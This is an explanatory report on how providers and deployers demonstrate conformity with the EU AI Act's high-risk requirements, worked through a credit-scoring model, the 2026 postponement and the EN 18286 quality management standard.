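# How conformity with high-risk AI requirements is demonstrated in practice

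## What has to be shown, by whom and to whom

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, service or organisation meets the requirements that apply to it, and recording the result. In the European Union, manufacturers of toys, machinery and medical equipment have long had to do this before selling their products. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024) extends the practice to AI. It reserves its strictest product duties for "high-risk" systems. Anyone who sells such a system will first have to demonstrate that it meets seven articles of requirements, covering areas such as risk, data, human oversight and accuracy. These articles describe the required results but contain very little on how much evidence is enough, so developers, assessors and regulators have had to start working that out themselves.

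### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the Act's two routes into the high-risk category. One is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, and if the product must be assessed by an outside body. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of AI used in robot-assisted surgery. A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software in the same operating theatre that only saves staff time does not count, unless its failure could hurt someone.

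A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, whether or not any product law covers it. The annex lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, essential services and biometrics. Standard examples are credit scoring that can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan and software that sorts CVs for a recruiter.

A provider may treat a system covered by Annex III as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption is never available for systems that profile individuals. The provider must write down its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The company that would have to meet the high-risk requirements can therefore be the one that first decides whether they apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the database entry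 for these systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that data protection authorities and civil society groups objected. The final law kept the entry but shortened the form.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue classification guidelines covering these boundaries, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. Its general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also says that separate guidelines will cover how to meet the requirements.

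### Who carries the burden

The two roles that matter most are provider and deployer. The provider is the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring model under its own brand is a provider, and the bank that uses it to score its customers is a deployer. A bank that builds a model for itself and uses it under its own name is both.

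The provider does nearly all the work of demonstrating conformity. Deployers do not carry out the conformity assessment, but Article 26 requires them to follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies the system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would seem to meet the last of these conditions. The original provider must then hand over documentation and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer has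 to assemble its evidence without the original provider's help.

National authorities are the main audience. The provider must keep its documentation available to them for ten years after release and, on a reasoned request, demonstrate that the system conforms. An outside assessor, where one is involved, also sees the documentation. Deployers receive instructions for use, which must state the system's purpose, its limits and the accuracy they can expect. Importers and distributors check that the required documents and markings exist. The public can look up most Annex III systems in the EU database, with exceptions for critical infrastructure and for parts of policing and migration. None of these provisions gives a bank that uses a credit-scoring system, or a loan applicant it rejects, a right to the provider's full technical file.

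### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The requirements themselves fill one section of the Act:

- Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life, identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and brings them down to an acceptable level.
- Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and it requires the provider to examine them for bias.
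- Article 11 requires technical documentation, complete before release and kept up to date, that demonstrates compliance with the other articles.
- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can later trace how it functioned.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency, along with clear instructions, for deployers to interpret the system's output and use it properly.
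- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes the ability to disregard its output or stop it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three.

No article in this list sets a figure for how well a system must perform. The operative words are "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "acceptable". Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who decides this. It also requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, in practice usually by the provider. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but declaring an accuracy of 85% does not establish whether 85% is appropriate.

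The open wording is justified because the same section covers exam scoring, border control and surgery, and an error rate that is tolerable in one could be disastrous in another. Article 8 therefore ties every requirement to the system's intended purpose and to the state of the art, which changes over time. But this means two providers of near-identical hiring tools could pick different thresholds, pass their own tests and both declare conformity. The EU legislature had this problem in mind in 2026 when it wrote of the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" among member states.

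### Requirement, evidence, assessment, statement

Discussions of compliance often confuse four things: the requirement, the evidence, the assessment and the statement. For the accuracy of a credit-scoring model, the requirement is the "appropriate level" in Article 15. The evidence might be test results on past loan applications that the developers had kept out of the training data. In the assessment, someone compares those results with the requirement and decides whether they suffice. The provider then makes the statement by signing an EU declaration of conformity and putting a CE marking on the system or its documentation.

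A test and the conclusion drawn from it can go wrong separately. A sound test can lead to a mistaken conclusion, as when a good average hides poor results for young applicants. An assessor can also reason carefully from a test set that does not resemble real customers. *Conformity assessment*, an introductory page by the International Organization for Standardization, similarly distinguishes testing from certification. Testing determines an object's characteristics. Certification is an independent body's written assurance that the object meets specific requirements, which a laboratory report does not provide, however thorough the laboratory.

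Article 11 makes the evidence file a requirement of its own, so a provider with an inadequate file is in breach even if the system is excellent. Checking that the file is complete is not enough for an assessment, because a complete file may describe a poor system. The Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating "whether" a system fulfils the requirements, so an assessment can conclude that it does not.

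In its advice to the committees that draft its standards, ISO distinguishes three types of assessment by who does them. The manufacturer or supplier carries out a first-party assessment. A user or purchaser carries out a second-party assessment, as when a bank tests a vendor's model before signing the contract. An independent body carries out a third-party assessment. ISO wants its committees to write standards that all three parties can apply, without favouring any of them.

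The AI Act uses first-party and third-party assessment. It gives no formal role to the purchaser's own checks, although a bank may well learn more from running a model on its own customers than from any declaration. Independence is also a matter of degree. ISO (2020) added "impartiality" and "independence" as separate terms when it revised ISO/IEC 17000, its vocabulary for conformity assessment. Under the AI Act, a provider that needs an outside assessor can in most cases choose any body with the right designation, so the assessor is independent of the provider but chosen by it.

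### The product-safety model

The AI Act takes its system for demonstrating conformity from EU product law. The Commission's handbook on that law, the *Blue Guide*, applies mainly to goods that bear the CE mark. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a notice from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, describes the handbook as key to interpreting the rules, though not legally binding. It lists toys, pressure equipment, drones and medical equipment among the goods concerned.

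The legislature sets the result that a product must achieve and leaves the means open. Standards organisations then write detailed technical standards, which manufacturers may follow or ignore. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it, manufacturers can use it to demonstrate compliance, as the British government's guide *Using harmonised standards to place CE marked products on the market* explains. Under the AI Act, a system that follows such a standard is presumed to conform to the requirements that the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but its quality management system (its written procedures for development, testing and monitoring) must set out how it will meet the requirements.

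When the assessment is complete, the provider draws up the EU declaration of conformity and thereby assumes responsibility for compliance. It then affixes the CE (*Conformité Européenne*) marking, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. The marking is the provider's own indication that the product conforms, although buyers sometimes mistake it for a government seal of approval. If an outside body was responsible for the conformity assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A recruitment tool will normally have no such number, because its provider will have carried out the assessment.

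It is debatable how well the model suits AI, because standards committees have long experience with physical hazards but much less with discrimination or privacy. The legislature evidently saw this problem. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, and one ground for doing so is that the harmonised standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns".

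### Three routes

Article 43 sets out three procedures for assessing high-risk systems. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment alone, which is called internal control. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise emotions, go through either internal control or assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated for this work. The choice depends largely on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards. For products under Annex I, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the existing law for that product, and the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 become part of that procedure.

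| Type of system | Procedure | Who assesses | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses (credit scoring, recruitment) | Internal control | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Internal control, or notified body under the AI Act | The provider or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A (medical devices) | Procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | A notified body, or the manufacturer where that law allows it | 2 August 2028 |

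A product-based AI system is high-risk only if the product has to undergo third-party assessment, yet some product laws let manufacturers avoid that assessment by applying harmonised standards in full. Amendments in 2026 confirmed that manufacturers keep this option when they add a high-risk AI component. They may use it only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of Articles 9 to 15, so nobody can use it until those exist. The same amendments removed machinery from this group. Machines with AI safety components will fall under the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements.

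Self-assessment is therefore the rule for the uses that affect most people's lives. This arrangement is provisional under the Act, and the Commission may require assessment by notified bodies for more Annex III uses. In deciding, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

### The postponement

Under the original timetable, these duties would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

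The legislature gave two main reasons. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the national arrangements for conformity assessment. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Niestadt reports that the Commission's consultations also found delays in designating both the supervising authorities and the bodies that would carry out third-party assessments. A provider preparing for August 2026 would therefore have had no harmonised standard to follow and, in some countries, no authority to consult.

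Not everyone accepted that this justified a delay. Industry groups supported it, and two telecommunications associations wanted a longer one, lasting until a full year after the standards were in place. The European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the postponement, and non-governmental organisations had disputed the need for one. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical.

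The Commission had also proposed a moving start date. The duties would have begun six months (for Annex III) or twelve months (for products) after it confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Parliament and Council made those latest dates the fixed start dates. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the vote of 16 June, records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, and gives the purpose as ensuring that standards and support measures are in place. Fixed dates do not ensure this, because if the remaining standards are delayed again, the duties will still begin and providers will have to make their case from the wording of the articles alone.

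Many systems will not have to be assessed even then. The Act will not apply to the operators of a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals to the amending regulation, once one unit has been lawfully sold, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in the autumn of 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without its provider having to show that it meets Articles 9 to 15. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

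The Act does not yet require anyone to undergo a high-risk assessment. The postponement covers both the duty to undergo one (Article 16) and the classification rules (Article 6), so no system yet legally counts as high-risk. The rules on designating notified bodies are an exception and have applied since August 2025. No authority has therefore accepted or rejected a provider's evidence under these requirements, and no court has ruled on what "appropriate" means. Existing practice consists of preparations by companies and standards bodies, trials supervised by a regulator, and compliance with laws already in force, such as the EU's medical device rules or New York City's requirement of bias audits for hiring tools.

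## A credit-scoring model assessed by its own provider

Suppose a software firm has built a credit-scoring model for European banks. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that they will default on a loan within twelve months. The firm is the provider because it sells the model under its own brand. From 2 December 2027, the firm will have to assess such a model itself before putting it on the market.

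Annex VI of the Act sets out the internal control procedure in a few lines. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. It also verifies that the design and development process and the post-release monitoring are consistent with that documentation. Annex VI prescribes no test or sample size, and it allows the people who built the system to check it. The assessment therefore depends almost entirely on the material the provider has assembled by then.

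### Classification

Annex III covers AI systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats either purpose as sufficient, whether the score is a number, a ranking or a label. Classification depends on the intended purpose alone, so a model is covered even if a loan officer takes the final decision. The firm also cannot rely on a clause in its terms of service excluding high-risk uses if its brochures promote the model for lending decisions.

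The firm cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk, because the model profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation or reliability. A credit score for an individual is almost by definition such an evaluation. The Commission would also reject an argument that the score is one input among several and only prepares for a human assessment, since in its view a system that evaluates the particular case does more than prepare.

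Providers that can use the exemption have a fairly light burden of proof. Under the draft guidelines, they should document the system's purpose, why Annex III covers it, which exemption condition it meets, and why it does not profile anyone. An authority can ask for this documentation, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

Several related products fall outside the high-risk category. A model that scores companies is excluded as long as it does not evaluate anyone's personal finances. A system that only sets interest rates is also excluded, but one that combines pricing with a creditworthiness check is high-risk. Fraud detection is excluded if it is the system's main purpose, even if the bank later uses the output in its credit assessment. The Commission also excludes lending it does not consider essential, such as travel loans and premium credit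 cards, but the provider must be able to show that its system is intended solely for such lending.

These boundaries could still change. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have published one by early December.

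### Risks and data

Article 9 requires the firm to identify the foreseeable risks of its model, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The model could refuse people who would have repaid, or approve people who then fall into debt. It could be less accurate for applicants with short credit histories, such as young people and recent immigrants. A landlord might use the score to choose tenants, which the firm never intended. The firm has to remove or reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and give deployers the information they need. It does not have to deal with risks that neither design nor information could reasonably reduce, which would probably include a bank's decision to stop lending in poor districts.

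Article 10 requires the firm to document where its data came from, why they were originally collected, how it cleaned and labelled them, and what it assumes they measure. It must also identify gaps in the data and how to address them. Credit data have a well-known gap because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Rejected applicants have no repayment record, so the training and test data leave out part of the population the model will score.

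The firm could estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from the records of similar people whom lenders accepted. This costs little, but it assumes that the two groups behave alike. A bank could instead lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. That would give much stronger evidence, but some of the loans would go bad. Article 10 requires the data to be "sufficiently representative", and either method might meet that standard.

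Checking for bias is also difficult, because the firm can compare results only for groups it can identify. Banks know their customers' ages but seldom record ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act allowed providers to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and strict safeguards were in place. The 2026 amendments, as Osborne Clarke reproduces them, move these rules to a new Article 4a. Even with this permission, a provider without data on ethnicity can test for ethnic bias only indirectly, for instance by comparing results across postcodes.

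### How much testing is enough?

The firm must test its model against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. Suppose it chooses the detection rate, the share of defaulters whom the model had flagged as likely to default. Suppose also that, in a test on past loans, the model flagged 80% of the defaulters under 25.

The reliability of that figure depends on how many defaulters the subgroup contained, and the Act does not specify how many are enough. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of defaulters. With 200 defaulters, the interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%, and with 5,000, from about 78.9% to 81.1%.

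A small provider may not have access to enough loans for the larger sample. The relevant cases are defaults, so if 4% of borrowers under 25 default, the provider needs 5,000 loans to that group to find 200 cases and 125,000 loans to find 5,000.

The effect of a small sample also depends on the firm's rule for passing the model. Suppose the rule is that the lower end of the interval must be at least 75%. The model then fails with 200 cases and passes with 5,000, which rewards the firm for collecting more data. The firm might instead pass the model unless it finds a statistically significant difference between age groups. Suppose the detection rate is 74% for young borrowers, based on 200 cases, and 80% for everyone else, based on 5,000. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.2 to 12.2 percentage points, which includes zero, so the model passes. If the firm also had 5,000 cases for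 young borrowers and the detection rates were the same, the interval would be about 4.4 to 7.6 points and the model would fail, so this rule gives the firm a reason to collect less data.

The choice of metric matters as much as the sample. A model that flagged every applicant would have a detection rate of 100% and be useless. The firm also needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of repaying borrowers whom the model flagged. Banks lose money mainly through missed defaults, while false alarms harm creditworthy applicants. Making the model stricter reduces missed defaults but increases false alarms. No statistical method can determine the right balance between them, and Article 15 does not set one.

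The other requirements pose the same difficulty. One can imagine respectable evidence for each of the phrases below, but cannot know whether an authority would accept it.

| Wording in the Act | Evidence a provider might offer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" (Article 9) | Estimated frequency and severity of each harm before and after countermeasures | Who judges, and how many wrongful refusals are tolerable |
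| "Sufficiently representative" data (Article 10) | Comparison of the test data with a bank's real applicants by age, region and income | How close the match must be, and how to treat refused applicants |
| "Sufficiently transparent" operation (Article 13) | A trial in which loan officers interpret scores using only the instructions | How many of them must interpret the scores correctly |
| "Effectively overseen" by people (Article 14) | A trial with deliberately wrong scores, counting how many the staff notice | What share they must catch |
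| "Appropriate level of accuracy" (Article 15) | Detection and false-alarm rates on recent loans, with intervals for each subgroup | The minimum rates, the sample size and the choice of subgroups |
| "As resilient as possible" to errors (Article 15) | Tests with missing data, false entries and figures from a recession | How severe the tests must be |

Official help with these questions is limited. The Commission has not yet published its guidelines on the requirements, and Article 15 requires it to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy. EN 18286, the quality management standard published in October 2026, contains no accuracy figure for a credit model.

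### Attempts to turn the articles into checks

People who build software for regulated fields often complain that legal wording is vague. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of research on regulatory compliance in software. Of the 255 studies in that review that reported a challenge, 96 (about 38%) cited the abstractness of regulations.

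One response is to break the articles down into requirements that can be checked. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's obligations under eleven headings. Seven come from the Commission's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper divides each heading into smaller requirements and attaches methods for verifying them, drawing on international standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and scientific papers. Each method is either a control, which examines procedures and documents, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. The paper also records whether each method applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product.

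For the credit model, the firm would confirm that a loan officer can override a score. It would check the training data for underrepresented groups and apply fairness metrics across protected groups. It would also check the model's calibration, for example whether about 5% of applicants default when the model predicts a 5% risk. As a checklist, this is much more useful than the articles alone, and two providers that used it could at least compare their evidence item by item.

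The list gives assessors no standard for deciding when the evidence is good enough. The fairness item requires the assessor to verify that someone has applied fairness metrics, but it does not specify a satisfactory result. Calibration is the only method listed under accuracy. A model that gave every applicant the average risk would be well calibrated, because its predictions would be right on average, but it would be almost useless because it could not separate safer applicants from riskier ones. Of the 66 methods in the tables, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests, so a provider could complete most of the list without running the model.

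This imbalance partly reflects the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) extracted 111 candidate requirements from Articles 8 to 15 and reduced them to 87, partly by removing public bodies' duties and mere permissions. Four raters with backgrounds in AI then classified the remaining requirements. Only a minority of the requirements directly addressed risks specific to AI, and most concerned processes or documents. A sound process may reduce risk, but evidence that a firm followed it is different from evidence that the model works.

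Buscemi and colleagues tried out their mapping at the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania, on an AI system that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Under human oversight, they recorded that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions. The case shows that the mapping can be applied to a real industrial system, though the researchers present it as an illustration and the work was still under way. They describe the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. In places it goes further than the Act's articles on high-risk systems, for instance by including an independent ethics committee and the tracking of energy use. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues point out that the Act leaves environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct.

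Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues automated more of the process with TERE4AI, an open-source tool that stores the Act as a network of linked provisions and the duties extracted from them. The tool reads a system's documentation, proposes facts about the system, and applies fixed rules to determine its risk level. A language model then writes requirements for that system, each citing the duties behind it. The researchers ran TERE4AI on two public projects, a tool that ranks CVs and a medical imaging tool that also predicts body statistics from scans. They chose these projects because the documentation stated the facts needed for classification.

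The tool produced 250 requirements, 126 for the CV system and 124 for the imaging system. The researchers gave AI ethics experts a random sample of 37 of the requirements based on Articles 9 to 15. Five of the experts rated the whole sample. A majority of them rated all 37 as correct and complete (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) and 35 as clear, and judged 36 to be specific to the system in question.

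These results are good, but they do not show that the requirements were legally correct or that either system met them. The experts were not lawyers. They compared each requirement with the passages it cited, so a duty the tool had missed could not lower the tool's score. Almost all the ratings were high, and the experts agreed no more than chance would predict on which requirements were better or worse. A sixth expert, left out of the main figures because of incomplete ratings, was harsher and gave 9 of 17 requirements a low mark for clarity.

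The study is at least as informative about documentation. The tool looked for 44 facts about each system and could not find 38 for the CV system or 39 for the imaging system. All five experts agreed that the CV system was high-risk. Three said the imaging system was high-risk, one said it was prohibited and one could not tell. The tool made the Act's requirements specific to each system, but some experts remarked that subjective wording left open how much a developer has to do and how anyone would verify it.

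### The file and the assessment

The firm puts its evidence in the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV prescribes. The file begins with a general description of the system, covering its purpose, its version, the software and hardware it works with, and its instructions for use. In a much longer part on development, the firm explains the model's logic and main design choices, what the model optimises for, and what trade-offs the developers made. It also describes the training data, the measures for human oversight and cybersecurity, and the tests. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible.

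The file must also describe the risk management system and the credit-scoring system's limitations, including its expected accuracy for particular groups. It lists the harmonised standards the provider applied or, if the provider applied none, explains how the provider met the requirements. It records changes to the system and includes the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring after release. If the firm builds on another company's model or data service, it will need that supplier's cooperation to complete the file. Article 25 requires a written agreement on this, with an exception for most free and open-source components.

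Annex IV requires the provider to describe why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system, so an authority that reads the file can expect an argument as well as a number. For the credit model, a persuasive argument would explain why the firm accepted its balance between missed defaults and false alarms, and why it considered 200 defaults among young borrowers enough. The annex does not specify how good the explanation has to be.

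Small and medium-sized firms may supply the same elements in a simplified way, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above that size. Firms that choose this option must use a form that the Commission has to draw up, and notified bodies must accept it. The form reduces the paperwork but does not change the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so a start-up with a two-page account of its tests still has to show that the model's accuracy is appropriate.

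Once the file is complete, the firm carries out the checks in Annex VI. It first compares its written quality management procedures with the list in Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation and decides whether its evidence satisfies each requirement. This is the core of the assessment. Finally, it compares the file with what happened. If the file states that the developers fixed their thresholds before testing, for example, dated records should confirm it. A firm that takes the exercise seriously would give these checks to staff who did not build the model, although Annex VI does not require this.

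### Declaration, registration and monitoring

The firm then signs the EU declaration of conformity. The declaration must also state that the model complies with EU data protection law, because it processes personal data. The firm affixes the CE marking and enters the model in the EU database, with a copy of the declaration, the instructions for use, and a summary of the model's purpose, inputs and operating logic. Anyone will therefore be able to look up the model's declared accuracy, but not the tests behind it.

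After release, the firm must collect and analyse data on how the model performs. This is slow in credit scoring, because a prediction about the next twelve months takes twelve months to verify. In the meantime, the firm can watch for early signs of trouble, such as an increase in missed first payments or a change in the mix of applicants. If the firm has reason to think the model no longer meets the requirements, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the model and inform the banks concerned.

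The firm must also report serious incidents, which under the Act include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A scoring error that led banks to discriminate unlawfully could therefore be reportable even if nobody was injured. If the firm retrains the model in a way it did not plan for in the original assessment, it may have to repeat the assessment.

### When the provider is itself a bank

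A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use goes through the same internal control, but under Article 17 it is deemed to meet most of the requirements for a quality management system if it complies with EU financial rules on internal governance. The exceptions are risk management under the AI Act, monitoring after release, and the reporting of serious incidents. The bank keeps its technical documentation and logs with the records that financial law already requires, and it may combine its AI risk management with existing procedures. Its financial supervisor will normally also enforce the AI Act.

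This saves duplication, but it does not exempt the bank from Articles 9 to 15. The bank probably already has validation reports for its credit models, and much of their content will be useful. But banking rules on governance exist largely to keep banks sound, and a model can protect the bank's capital while refusing too many reliable borrowers from one group. The bank will therefore have to extend its validation to the applicants it rejects, for whom it has the least data.

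### What the deploying bank has to show

If a bank buys the software firm's model, its main duty under Article 26 is to use the model according to the instructions. The bank decides how risky an applicant must be before it refuses a loan, and both detection and false-alarm rates depend on that cut-off. If the firm measured a detection rate of 80% at one cut-off and the bank uses another, the declared figure doesn't apply to the bank's decisions. Good instructions would give results for several cut-offs, and a careful bank would record which one it chose and why.

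The bank must also ensure that the data it enters are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. It could easily produce training certificates and job descriptions to show that the people overseeing the model are competent. Records of how often staff overrule the model are better evidence of what happens in practice, but they are hard to interpret because an override rate near zero might mean that the model is excellent or that nobody questions it. A trial with planted errors would help to show which is true.

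The Act again accepts compliance with financial rules on internal governance as meeting the duty to monitor the model. If the bank has reason to think the model presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use. The bank must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the model's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a model that predicts default within twelve months, because the bank would delete the records before it could compare the predictions with the results.

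The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation may help a rejected applicant spot a wrong income figure, but it would not reveal whether the model makes more errors for people of the applicant's age, because detecting that requires data from many cases.

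The bank has one further duty that most private companies do not. Before first using the model, it must assess the impact on fundamental rights under Article 27. This requirement applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services, but it also names deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The assessment has to cover:

- the bank's processes in which it will use the model
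- how long and how often it intends to use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the Commission's AI Office must develop. The bank may rely on earlier assessments of similar cases or on one carried out by the provider, and it may refer to or reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment. It must update the information when circumstances change.

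Article 27 requires the bank to notify the authority, but not to wait for approval. It also doesn't require any measurements, so a bank could write that young applicants face a risk of unfair refusal without finding out how large the risk is. In a stronger assessment, the bank would run the model on last year's applications before using it to make decisions, and compare refusal rates and errors between age groups. New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools are based on this kind of comparison. The bank's results would also be useful to the firm that built the model, which may never have tested it on that bank's customers.

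### Should providers assess themselves?

The first argument for internal control is that the firm already has the data, the code and the people who know where the model is weak, while an outside assessor would have to learn all this from the firm. The EU legislature also doubted that there were enough qualified outside assessors. A recital to the Act justifies limiting third-party assessment, at least at first, on the grounds that professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, where the risks are different.

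*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. This estimate should be treated with some caution because the cost depends on how much evidence is enough. Collecting data on 125,000 loans to young borrowers would cost far more than collecting data on 5,000. Whatever the amount, an outside assessor's fee would add to it, and would burden small firms most.

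Supporters can also point to safeguards beyond self-assessment. Authorities can demand the technical file and the data sets. A provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and its signed declaration makes it hard to blame anyone else. Banks have their own reasons to avoid a model that predicts badly.

Commercial pressure corrects errors that hurt lenders much more reliably than errors that hurt applicants. A bank notices when the model approves people who then default, because it loses money. When the model refuses someone who would have repaid, the bank loses a little profit without noticing, and the applicant cannot prove the mistake. Applicants therefore depend largely on the assessment for protection. Under internal control, the firm chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, even though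 it needs a favourable result to make a sale.

An outside assessor would face the same undefined "appropriate level of accuracy" and would depend on the provider for its fee. The TERE4AI ratings also suggest that experts who see only documents may find little to criticise. But an outside assessor would have less to gain than the provider from a low threshold, and after reading the files of ten credit models it could recognise an unusually weak one, which a provider that has seen only its own file cannot do.

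Internal control is therefore easiest to defend where authorities regularly inspect files and publish their findings. Without such inspections, the Commission will have little evidence for deciding whether more Annex III uses should require assessment by a notified body, because the public database will contain only providers' instructions and declarations, and every provider will have declared that its system conforms.

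## EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to give a presumption of conformity

When the credit-scoring firm assesses its own model, it first checks its quality management system (QMS) against Article 17. Since October 2026 providers have had an official standard for such systems, EN 18286, which is the first to give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Authorities must therefore assume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The standard makes less difference to a firm that has to show that a credit model is accurate and fair, although CEN and CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, says "This standard changes everything."

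### From request to citation

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21. The European Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The European Files, a magazine on EU policy, lists the ten subjects of the request: risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. In June 2025 the Commission replaced this request with one based on the final Act. By then JTC 21 had missed the first of its two deadlines.

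In February 2025 about a dozen officials compared all the drafts with a checklist for harmonised standards. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The European Commission described these results a year later in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, because the Commission had judged the standard's concept of risk and overall objective too different from the Act's.

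In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the members' formal vote, which normally follows the public enquiry, if the result of the enquiry is positive. Interested parties can comment during the enquiry through their national standards body, and CEN and CENELEC can deal with those comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first version may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

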